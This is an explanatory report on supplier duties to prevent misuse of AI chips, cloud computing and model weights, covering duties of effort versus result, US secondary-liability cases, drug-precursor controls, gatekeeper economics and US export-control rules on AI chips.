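# Supplier duties to prevent misuse of AI chips, cloud computing and model weights

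## What would it mean for a supplier to guarantee how its product is used?

Supplier duties to prevent misuse are legal obligations on companies that sell chips, rent out computing power or develop models for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments forbid certain uses of these products, but the people who break the rules are often abroad or anonymous. Because the large suppliers are few and easy to find, lawmakers have tried to make them partly responsible for what their customers do.

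It is hard to settle how far a supplier's duty to prevent misuse should extend, because AI chips, cloud computing and model weights are general-purpose inputs with both lawful and unlawful uses. A server that models proteins for a hospital could model warheads for an army without any change to the hardware. Downstream misuse is use for a prohibited purpose by a customer or anyone further along the supply chain. A supplier can promise to take reasonable precautions against such misuse, or it can guarantee that the misuse will not happen. A supplier that gives a guarantee is responsible for misuse even if it took every reasonable precaution.

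### Weights, training and inference

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), carries out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these weights. A program repeatedly runs examples from a large data set through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a particular job through a shorter round of training on a smaller data set. Inference is running the model to get answers.

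The stages need very different amounts of hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected a leading training run that year to use tens of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning can need a tiny fraction of that. The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy can pass it on and, with enough hardware, run or fine-tune the model.

### Three prohibited purposes

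Prohibited purposes vary, which affects what a supplier could notice. A foreign military laboratory might obtain chips that US export rules bar it from having. A developer might train a kind of model that the law does not permit. Such a ban is only a proposal so far, and *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to develop chip monitoring that could verify that only permitted training is running. Someone might also use an image model to make a sexual picture of a real person without that person's consent. This kind of harm is behind an EU ban on such systems, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

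In the military case, the offence depends on who the user is, since a university could lawfully run the same calculations. In the training case, it depends on what the computers do, whoever owns them. In the case of the picture, it depends on the content of one output and on a fact outside the computer, whether the person agreed. Checking identity papers might catch the laboratory, but it would not stop someone from making the picture.

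### The path of one chip

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) observes that Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips. Nvidia sends its designs to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which fabricates the chips and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips require. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no alternative packager at comparable scale or yield, and concludes that monitoring production is feasible. TSMC is therefore well placed to know how many chips exist, but it has no particular reason to know who will run them.

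A server maker then builds the chips into complete computers. Supermicro of California, for example, combines Nvidia's GPUs with processors, memory, networking and cooling, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The server maker deals with the buyer, or at least sees the buyer's paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports that Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells these servers only to approved buyers, who sign a promise not to pass them to sanctioned parties, and that an order of eight or more triggers a site inspection.

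Selling through a distributor can keep a server maker from checking the buyer. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that a trading firm ordered 130 servers through a distributor listed on the stock exchange, and that Supermicro therefore never examined where the trading firm's money came from. Inspectors who visited the site found that it lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for 130 servers, but the sale still went ahead, allegedly with help from staff at Supermicro's subsidiary and at Nvidia Taiwan. If the allegations are true, the use of a distributor explains why the money went unchecked, but people who had evidence that the site was unsuitable still let the order through.

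How much a supplier can learn about the use of its product depends partly on what it spends on looking and what its contracts entitle it to open and inspect. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and called the supply chain "complicated and vast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the leak was with "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export controls, but Business Today reports Huang as saying that the company has very little visibility beyond them. Still, Nvidia had visited a data centre in Malaysia in connection with Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore,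 and it suspended shipments to Megaspeed after failing to get permission to open certain boxes at one site.

The next holder is the data centre, which knows where the chip is because it installed it. The owner often rents the chips out over a network, which makes it a cloud provider. The renter may be in another country and never touch the hardware. This is called remote access and, unlike smuggling, it doesn't involve moving chips across a border.

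According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud provider learns its customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses they connect from, though customers can fake much of this. Providers also record which hardware a customer rents and for how many hours, which the customer can almost never falsify. Power consumption and network traffic give further clues. But providers typically cannot, by design, inspect the customer's code and data.

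The cloud customer may be a model developer, who knows what data went into the model and what it is meant to do. If the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and offers the model over the internet, users' requests and the model's replies pass through those machines, and the developer can read them if its privacy terms allow. If it publishes the weights, it sees neither. Only the final user is sure to know what the model is being used for.

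### From no duty to a guarantee

Lawmakers can choose among at least seven positions, here in rough order of strictness.

1. No duty. The user alone answers for the misuse. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses a close relative of this option for companies that modify other companies' models: lawmakers add no new regulation, and instead clarify how the ordinary law of civil wrongs applies or publish voluntary guidance.
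2. A duty not to supply knowingly. The supplier breaks the law only if it knows of the forbidden use.
3. A duty to check customers. Before supplying, the seller verifies who the buyer is, who owns it and what it intends to do (a know-your-customer check, or KYC).
4. A duty to build reasonable safeguards into the product, such as a model's refusal to undress people in photographs.
5. A duty to monitor and report, which continues for as long as the customer uses the product.
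6. A licence before each sale. A government office decides whether the sale may go ahead.
7. A guarantee. The supplier answers for misuse whatever care it took.

The order is only rough. Getting a licence is a heavy burden before a sale, but the state then shares the judgement about the buyer, and the seller may have little left to do unless the licence carries conditions. With a monitoring duty, the sale can go ahead, but the seller's obligations continue for years.

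A well-known weakness of the duty not to supply knowingly is that it gives sellers a reason not to ask questions. US export law addresses this by counting awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and by allowing knowledge to be inferred from ignored warning signs. Even so, a supplier is harder to hold liable when the misuse occurs further down the supply chain. If the chips really did leak from a customer's customer's customer, Nvidia has a serious defence under a knowledge rule, some defence under a duty to check customers, depending on how far down the chain the checks must reach, and none under a guarantee.

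*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a register of who holds each advanced chip, which comes close to a guarantee without putting the whole burden on the chip designer. If a chip goes missing, the latest recorded holder is responsible. Each company therefore has a reason to be careful about who receives its chips, since it remains responsible until it can record a handover. The register would need random audits to be credible.

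### Effort and result

The ranking reflects a distinction that lawyers use well beyond technology, between duties of effort and duties of result. A duty of effort requires a party to do what a reasonable person in its position would do, while a duty of result requires it to bring about an outcome. A guarantee is a duty of result, whereas most of the positions above concern effort, at least in part.

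The clearest illustrations come from the model contract rules for international commerce that UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental body for private law, published with official comments. A distributor that promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 has broken its contract, however hard it tried. If a distributor instead promises its best efforts to expand sales, a judge must compare its advertising, customer visits and service with what a reasonable distributor would have done.

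Contracts are often unclear about which duty the parties meant. The rules list four things to consider: the wording, the price and other terms, the degree of risk in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. In one example from the comments, a space agency undertakes to launch a satellite when 22% of past launches have failed. It owes only diligence, because nobody could expect it to guarantee an orbit. A firm that promises to deliver 20 tons of steel on 30 June, however, owes the delivery itself. A company that trains another firm's engineers in a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it, because that depends on whether they turn up and pay attention.

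Preventing misuse looks much more like the satellite and the training course than like the steel, because the outcome depends on a customer who may be lying. Suppose a seller makes 1,000 sales a year and checks them so well that each carries only a 0.1% risk of diversion, independently of the others. The chance of a year with no diversion is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so even this careful seller would break a guarantee against diversion in most years.

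The analogy has limits. In the training example, it is fair to excuse the trainer because the firm that might complain of failure is the one whose engineers were inattentive. A chip seller owes its duty to the public or the state, not to the customer who lied. UNIDROIT's factors also help determine what two parties intended, whereas a legislature can impose a duty of result on a supplier who never agreed to one. Courts already do something similar in accident law. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that strict liability, which applies regardless of how much care the defendant took, usually covers abnormally dangerous activities and many questions of product liability. Negligence, the ordinary alternative, requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

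A duty of effort can still be demanding. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American decision that a tugboat owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none. The court's reason was that common practice does not determine what is reasonable. By the same reasoning, a cloud company could not defend weak identity checks merely by showing that its competitors' checks were equally weak.

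A supplier can owe a duty of result on some matters and a duty of best efforts on others. UNIDROIT's comments give the example of a repair firm that owes best efforts on the quality of the repair and a definite result on the replacement of certain spare parts. Similarly, according to A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, the International Court of Justice found that climate treaties oblige states to use best efforts towards some aims and to achieve specific outcomes, such as adopting national policies. In these examples, the duty of result covers something largely within the party's own control. A chip seller could fairly owe a result on its own acts, such as obtaining a licence before shipping and keeping complete records, and only best efforts on what strangers do with the chips afterwards.

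A guarantee would shift the cost of misuse to the supplier, but it would not make misuse impossible. The supplier could respond by raising its prices, buying insurance, selling only to customers it knows well or leaving the market. To enforce the guarantee, someone would still have to discover the misuse and trace the product back to its supplier.

### Observing, cutting off and taking back

Whether a strict duty is reasonable depends heavily on what the supplier can do about misuse. AI chips, cloud computing and model weights differ in whether the supplier can observe their use, cut off supply, and recall what it has already supplied.

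| Input | Observe use? | Cut off supply? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Little beyond the direct buyer | Future sales, support and updates | Only with the holder's cooperation or a seizure |
| Rented computing | Customer, quantity and probably type of work; not content | Yes, by closing the account | The hardware never left; the customer's results may have |
| Published weights | No | No, once copies circulate | No |

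Such a guarantee is most feasible for rented computing. Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible, and think providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference using data that many of them already collect. In one experiment they cite, a classifier distinguished ten types of model with 95% accuracy. They sensibly add that a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that readings from the chip itself reliably reveal the training of language models when the operator is not hiding it, but that the results are less clear when the operator tries to pass training off as inference.

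Whether a cloud provider can detect misuse depends on which purpose is prohibited. It has a fair chance of detecting a prohibited training run, or a military laboratory if it looks closely at who owns the customer. It has almost no chance of detecting a prohibited sexual image, because it would have to read the customer's data. A developer that hosts its own model is better placed to detect such images. Closing an account also doesn't undo earlier misuse, since a customer can train a model on rented chips and copy it out of the data centre before the account is closed.

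Chip suppliers are less able to guarantee use because a sale hands over the chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume end use can be verified after the sale but do not themselves provide a way to verify it. The seller retains some leverage. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that, according to Nvidia, smuggled servers are often short-lived because they receive no official support or software updates, but the smuggling has continued. Chips are still easier to control than weights because each chip is a physical object in one place, which inspectors can count and customs officers can seize.

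Published weights fail all three tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the risks of released models spread internationally and irreversibly, and that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Developers also can't stop misuse by closing accounts, because people can run published weights without one.

Several writers would tie the duty to these abilities. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers, starting with computing power, and would assign liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer that failed. *From Compute to Coercion* would scale a cloud company's duties to the severity and likelihood of the harm and to the company's knowledge, control, means and leverage over the customer. If duties follow control, however, a developer could escape them by publishing its model's weights, because publication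 ends its control. Basing the duties on the developer's position before release avoids this problem, since it still holds the only copy then and can decide whether to publish.

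## When has the law made sellers of ordinary goods answer for their customers' misuse?

Between 1984 and 2026, the US Supreme Court decided five cases in which plaintiffs tried to hold a supplier liable for another person's wrong, which lawyers call secondary liability. The cases involved video recorders, file-sharing software, social media, guns and internet connections. The suppliers lost only the file-sharing case, where they had courted customers who meant to break the law. Legislatures have demanded more of sellers than the courts have, for example of those selling chemicals that can be made into illegal drugs, but mostly by telling them what to check, record and report.

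### Video recorders and file sharing

In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ended a suit by two film studios, Universal and Disney, against the maker of the Betamax home video recorder. Betamax owners were copying the studios' programmes from television. The studios sought damages and a ban on making and selling the machine, but sought nothing from any owner. Their own survey found that 75.4% of owners used the machine half or most of the time for "time-shifting", or recording a programme to watch once later.

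Sony won by five votes to four. The majority found no precedent in copyright law for holding a seller liable merely because it should have known that some customers would copy unlawfully. It borrowed patent law's rule that selling a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses, doesn't make the seller an infringer. The recorder only had to be capable of substantial lawful use, even if most of its use was unlawful, and time-shifting was enough.

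The majority also considered people who were not parties to the case. A win for the studios would have given them control over a machine they had not invented, although they owned well below 10% of the programmes on television and many other producers were content to let viewers record.

The Court reached a different result in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005, reproduced by FindLaw). Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let users copy files directly from one another's computers, so the files did not pass through the companies' servers. A statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted, and the companies conceded that most downloads were unlawful. Lower courts had still ruled for the companies, because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not know of specific infringements when they could have acted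 on them.

The Supreme Court unanimously revived the case. It reasoned that when a product has lawful uses, a court can't presume that the seller wanted the unlawful ones, but it can still rely on actual evidence that the seller did. Under this rule, called inducement, a company that distributes a product to promote unlawful use, and shows that aim by clear words or other active steps, is liable for the resulting infringement.

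There was plenty of evidence of unlawful intent. Both companies had pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had already sued, and StreamCast's internal papers described a plan to become Napster's successor. Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both made their money from advertising, so more copying meant more revenue. The Court said, however, that neither a failure to filter nor revenue that grows with use would prove unlawful intent by itself.

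### Terrorist videos and smuggled guns

A gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their software had recommended ISIS posts to people likely to be interested.

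In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the family of a nightclub attack victim had adequately alleged that social media companies knew they played some role in ISIS's enterprise, but it unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in a particular wrong, here the attack, and nobody alleged that the gunman had planned it on the platforms. The less help a defendant gave, the clearer its guilty purpose must be. The companies had treated ISIS much as they treated billions of other users, and the family complained mainly that they had not done enough to remove it.

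The justices found no duty requiring such companies to drop customers who use the service for illegal ends. They added that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not make a company complicit when its inaction was so remote from the wrongdoing. A legislature that wants cloud providers to cut off dangerous customers should therefore penalize the failure to do so directly, since aiding-and-abetting law may not.

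The supply chain was longer in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), in which Mexico's government sued seven American gun makers and a wholesaler for billions of dollars. The makers sell to wholesalers, who sell to dealers. Some dealers then sell to "straw purchasers", who buy guns for people who cannot lawfully buy them. Mexico has a single gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, according to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, but its government said that 70% to 90% of the guns police recover at crime scenes there were trafficked from the United States.

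A 2005 statute protects the gun industry from most suits over criminal misuse of its products. One exception applies when a company knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation causes the harm. Mexico argued that gun makers had done this by aiding dealers' illegal sales. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, although it had little doubt that such sales took place and that the makers knew about them. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that they had aided, and it repeatedly said in its complaint that the makers sold to honest and rogue dealers on the same terms. The Court held that this showed indifference to illegal sales, which does not amount to aiding them. The law firm Weil (2025) draws from the opinion the general rule that merchants are not responsible for every crime their customers commit, even when they know that some fraction of sales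 will end in misuse.

A chip designer whose products reach smugglers through server makers and distributors is in roughly the same legal position as the gun makers were, as long as it doesn't know which distributor is supplying them. The comparison applies only to civil suits of this kind. Export law has its own test of knowledge, which is easier to meet.

### An internet provider with 163,148 warnings

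Not knowing who the wrongdoers were had helped the gun makers. It was less obvious that Cox, an American internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, could say the same. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and could end a subscriber's service after 13 notices. In practice it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox argued that its system had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 for each.

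On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that verdict in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Seven justices held that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, so knowing about the infringement and responding weakly is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it had no substantial lawful use.

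Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. She thought the ordinary law of aiding and abetting should still apply, which sometimes lets a court infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may count as intending to help even without wanting anyone to die. In her view, Cox avoided liability because each notice identified only an internet connection, which might serve a family, a university hall or a smaller internet company with thousands of customers. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, a provider could sign up a customer without risking liability even if he announced that a rival had cut him off for years of piracy.

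The two approaches give the same result for a provider that can identify only households, but they could differ completely for a cloud provider, which usually has an account holder's name and can act against that customer alone.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) expects the decision to make it harder to win suits against AI companies whose users infringe copyright. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) predicts that defendants will try to extend it to trademark law. Extending it would be a significant change, because trademark law has been stricter on suppliers. A manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying a merchant it knows is passing off the goods under someone else's mark, even if it did not encourage the fraud.

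### What turned a seller into a participant

General knowledge that some customers would break the law was not enough to make the seller liable in any of the five cases. The number of offenders made little difference. Most Grokster downloads were unlawful, but the companies lost because of their own conduct towards the people doing it. By that standard, a company that advertised an image model as a way to undress strangers would risk liability even if the same model could retouch holiday photographs. A company that sells a general-purpose server, says nothing about weapons and treats every buyer alike probably would not.

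It is disputed whether a supplier should be liable because it knows that a particular customer is misusing its product. That knowledge is enough for liability in trademark law, for now. In Cox, the majority held that it is not enough in copyright, though it might have been enough for the two concurring justices. Where such knowledge does count, suppliers again have a reason not to ask customers what they are doing.

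Vicarious liability, an older doctrine in copyright law, comes closer to a guarantee. It applies to a party that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if that party doesn't know about the infringement. American courts have applied it to dance halls whose hired bands played songs without permission, but not to landlords who collected a fixed rent from an infringing tenant. In a 1963 case that the U.S. Supreme Court described in its Betamax opinion, a chain of shops let another firm run its record counters in return for 10% or 12% of the takings. The firm sold bootleg records, and the chain was liable because it could police its own counters.

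Cox defeated this claim in the appeals court because it charged a flat monthly fee and so earned nothing extra from piracy. A cloud provider looks somewhat more like the chain of shops, because it bills by use and can close an account at any time. But it earns no more from an unlawful hour of computing than from a lawful one, so a court might well decide that it does not profit from the misuse in the required sense.

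### Duties that do not depend on intent

None of these decisions prevents a legislature from imposing stricter duties on sellers. The majority in Cox observed that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's conduct, it ordinarily says so expressly. In the gun case, Justice Jackson wrote separately that Mexico was challenging industry practices that legislatures had declined to prohibit.

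Under the 2005 gun statute, victims have done better by alleging violations of record-keeping rules than by making broad claims that the industry endangers the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the statute's exception expressly covers sellers who make false entries in required records, and those who help sell a gun with "reasonable cause to believe" that the buyer is barred from owning one. A New York court let a suit over straw purchases go ahead against a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer because the plaintiffs had alleged violations of the federal record-keeping rules. Federal appeals courts have rejected suits that relied on broad public nuisance laws.

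In 1998, Congress gave internet companies an incentive to act against customers who infringe copyright. A provider that adopts and reasonably implements a policy of dropping repeat infringers gets a "safe harbor", a defence against certain copyright claims. The policy is voluntary, and its appeal depends on the risk of being held liable without it. Justice Sotomayor argued that the decision in Cox has removed that risk and so made the safe harbor obsolete.

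The nearest match to AI inputs is probably drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose and is also a starting material for methamphetamine. The 1988 United Nations convention on drug trafficking requires its parties to criminalise the supply of listed chemicals by anyone who knows they are for illicit production, and to monitor international trade in these chemicals for suspicious transactions.

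The US Controlled Substances Act makes it a crime to distribute a listed chemical while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that someone will use it to make an illegal drug, even if the seller does not want this to happen. Appeals courts disagree about how much less than actual knowledge "reasonable cause to believe" requires, and one has required something close to actual knowledge. Sellers must also identify their customers, keep records, and report orders of extraordinary size or with unusual methods of payment. A seller who negligently fails to keep a record or make a report faces a penalty even if no drug was made.

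Under US federal law, a pharmacy may sell one person no more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day, must keep it where customers cannot reach it, and generally must check identification and record the sale in a logbook. EU law requires suppliers of the most sensitive drug precursors to hold a licence and obtain a signed declaration of the buyer's intended use. Bank rules on customer identity and EU rules on explosives ingredients impose similar requirements.

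None of these rules makes sellers guarantee that their customers will not misuse the goods. A pharmacist who checks the customer's identification, stays within the sales limit and completes the logbook is not liable if the customer later makes methamphetamine. Some of the duties are close to duties of result, but they concern the seller's own acts, such as holding a licence or staying below a quantity limit. Even the federal penalty for selling above the daily limit depends on what the seller knew.

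Precursor control has had mixed results. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied a 1995 US government action that disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. But producers evidently found other sources, because the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly returned to theirs within about eighteen months.

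### The economic case for supplier duties

Legal economists justify supplier duties with Guido Calabresi's argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, whoever is morally to blame. If a cloud provider can stop a dangerous customer with a $1,000 check, while the victims would have to spend millions to protect themselves, the provider should bear the cost of the harm. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts ask only which party is better placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. This test favours guarantees, under which a supplier is liable for harm however careful it was. A court need not work out how much care was reasonable, because the liable party has every reason to do so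 itself.

The argument depends on the supplier really being that party. Reinier Kraakman examined when this is so in *Gatekeepers* (1986), an article about third parties who can prevent misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts. He set four conditions for a successful gatekeeper duty:

- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it
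- gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to prevent it
- they can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have in the market
- legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost

AI inputs plausibly meet the first condition when the wrongdoer is a foreign army or an anonymous user abroad. The second is also easy to accept, since a seller earns as much from a smuggler as from any other customer. The third is the hardest to meet, because a gatekeeper can achieve little if the wrongdoer can go to another supplier, as the methamphetamine producers apparently did. It is more likely to be met for leading chips, which few companies design, than for rented computing, which many companies sell. Whether the fourth holds depends on which purpose the law prohibits.

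Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to avoid it. Someone with $50,000 in savings loses the same $50,000 in court whether the damage was $1 million or $1 billion. This is also a good reason to hold a wealthy supplier liable for a user's misuse. But a supplier can also be too poor to pay for the harm, and under Shavell's analysis that affects the choice between a duty of care and a guarantee.

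### A worked example

In this invented example, a supplier has 10,000 honest customers, each worth $5,000 a year in profit, and 10 misusers, each of whom causes $10 million of harm a year. (The example ignores the small profit on the misusers.) A screening programme costs $10 million a year, catches 8 of the 10 misusers and wrongly refuses 200 honest customers (2%). A court applying a duty of care would regard this screening as reasonable and would reliably notice if it were missing.

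| | No duty | Duty of care | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customers served | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Misusers served | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of screening | 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Compensation paid | 0 | 0 | $20 million |
| Supplier's profit | $50 million | $39 million | $19 million |
| Harm left with victims | $100 million | $20 million | 0 |
| Profit minus all harm | −$50 million | $19 million | $19 million |

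With no duty, the supplier has no financial reason to screen, because screening would cost it $11 million (the programme plus the profit on 200 lost customers) and the harm prevented would have fallen on others. Either a duty of care or a guarantee would give it a reason, for an overall gain of $69 million. In this table, a guarantee prevents no more harm than a duty of care, but it moves the remaining $20 million of harm from the victims to the supplier, which may be fair to the victims. It would also encourage the supplier to look for a better check, since catching the last two misusers would save it up to $20 million. Under a duty of care, the supplier has little reason to do more than the court considers reasonable.

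The supplier turns away 200 honest customers and only 8 misusers, so about 96% of the people it refuses are innocent. The check is fairly good, since it is right about 80% of the misusers and 98% of the honest customers, but honest customers outnumber misusers by a thousand to one. A refusal is therefore a much better reason for a second look than for a report to the police. The supplier could spend about $4,800 re-examining each of the 208 before the reviews cost more than the $1 million of lost profit they might recover.

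A guarantee can make over-refusal worse. If a supplier must pay $10 million for each customer who misuses its product, it loses money on average by serving any $5,000 customer with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of misuse. It will want to turn away a small foreign laboratory with incomplete papers, even if the laboratory is 99.9% likely to be honest. The supplier's calculation doesn't include what the laboratory loses by being refused.

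Shavell's point about assets matters if the owners withdraw each year's profit before the claims arrive, leaving $25 million in the company. Under a guarantee, skipping the screening saves $11 million a year. Claims then rise from $20 million to $100 million, but the company can lose only its $25 million, which is $5 million more than it would have owed with screening, so it does not screen. Under a duty of care it does screen, because screening frees it from liability and protects the whole $25 million. In this example, a guarantee leads the company to screen only if it has more than $31 million to lose, while a duty of care does so above $11 million. Catastrophic harm could exceed the assets of almost any company, so a guarantee without compulsory insurance or minimum assets may produce less care than a duty of care, even though the duty looks weaker.

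The example also assumes that a refused misuser gives up. If all eight go to another supplier, society pays $11 million and prevents no misuse. The screening is worth its cost only if at least two of them fail to find another supplier.

A guarantee may also drive useful products off the market, a danger that worried the justices in the Betamax and Grokster cases. Suppose the supplier has a further $25 million a year in fixed costs. It would make $14 million a year under the duty of care but lose $6 million under the guarantee. It could make up the loss by charging each honest customer about $612 more, if no rival outside the law's reach undercut it. A developer that gives its model weights away has no price to raise, so its obvious response to a guarantee would be to stop publishing them.

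## What must a seller of AI chips find out about its buyers?

US export law sets the most detailed duties for sellers of AI chips. A seller must find out where its chips are going, who will receive them and where the receiving company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Sometimes it must also find out what the chips will compute, and for whom. The government can fine a seller even for an innocent mistake in its own shipments, but the seller is generally liable for what later holders do with the chips only if it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

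### Item, destination, user and use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the US export rules. They cover shipments out of the United States, onward shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they bind a Taiwanese foundry or a Malaysian server dealer as well as Nvidia. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 because, according to its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China uses such chips to speed up military decisions and to improve the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear ones.

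A seller starts by checking whether its product is on the control list. For AI chips this depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. The main entry for data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, because it performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A second test, for performance relative to the chip's area, catches some weaker chips. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS added this test to stop buyers from combining a larger number of smaller chips to get the same power.

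The seller must next find out where the chips are going. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The table shows how data-centre chips have been treated since a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is based mainly on A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and The National Law Review (2026). A "presumption of denial" means that BIS normally refuses a licence.

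| Destination | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes | Case by case for chips up to the H200 class, if the exporter meets certain conditions; otherwise a presumption of denial |
| Other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Groups D:1 and D:4, which include many countries in Central Asia and the Middle East | Yes | Presumption of approval |
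| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for approved entities | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered companies | Case by case |
| Most other countries, such as Japan | Not on account of the destination | |

Even if the destination doesn't require a licence, a sale may need one because of who the buyer is or how the chips will be used. Nobody may supply controlled goods to a company on the Entity List without a licence. AI chips also need a licence, wherever they are going, if they are for a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. According to the guidance, an exporter may also need a licence if it knows that a foreign cloud provider will use the chips to train an AI model for a Chinese party, and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

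A buyer's ownership is harder to check than whether its name is on a list. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that in September 2025 BIS automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. BIS then suspended this rule until 9 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists a later notice whose title refers to extending the suspension. The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese-owned subsidiaries.

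### What counts as knowledge

Many of the controls on users and uses apply only if the exporter has "knowledge", but an exporter cannot avoid them by deliberately staying ignorant. Export law defines knowledge broadly, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) quotes the definition as including "an awareness of a high probability".

Under the guidance, exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. Suppose a three-month-old company orders 500 servers and gives a freight depot as its address. The seller's manager suspects that the servers will go on to China, and tells the sales staff not to ask. That instruction is evidence against the seller under the export rules, although it would protect the seller if the rules required actual knowledge.

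The regulations do not define "high probability" as a percentage. The test seems to apply to each particular transaction, so a seller that expects one sale in a thousand to be diverted, without knowing which, does not "know" that any given sale will be. Likewise, general knowledge of misuse was not enough in the civil cases on guns and internet connections. But under export law, a few odd details in one order can amount to knowledge, even if the seller did not want the chips to reach China and did nothing to encourage it.

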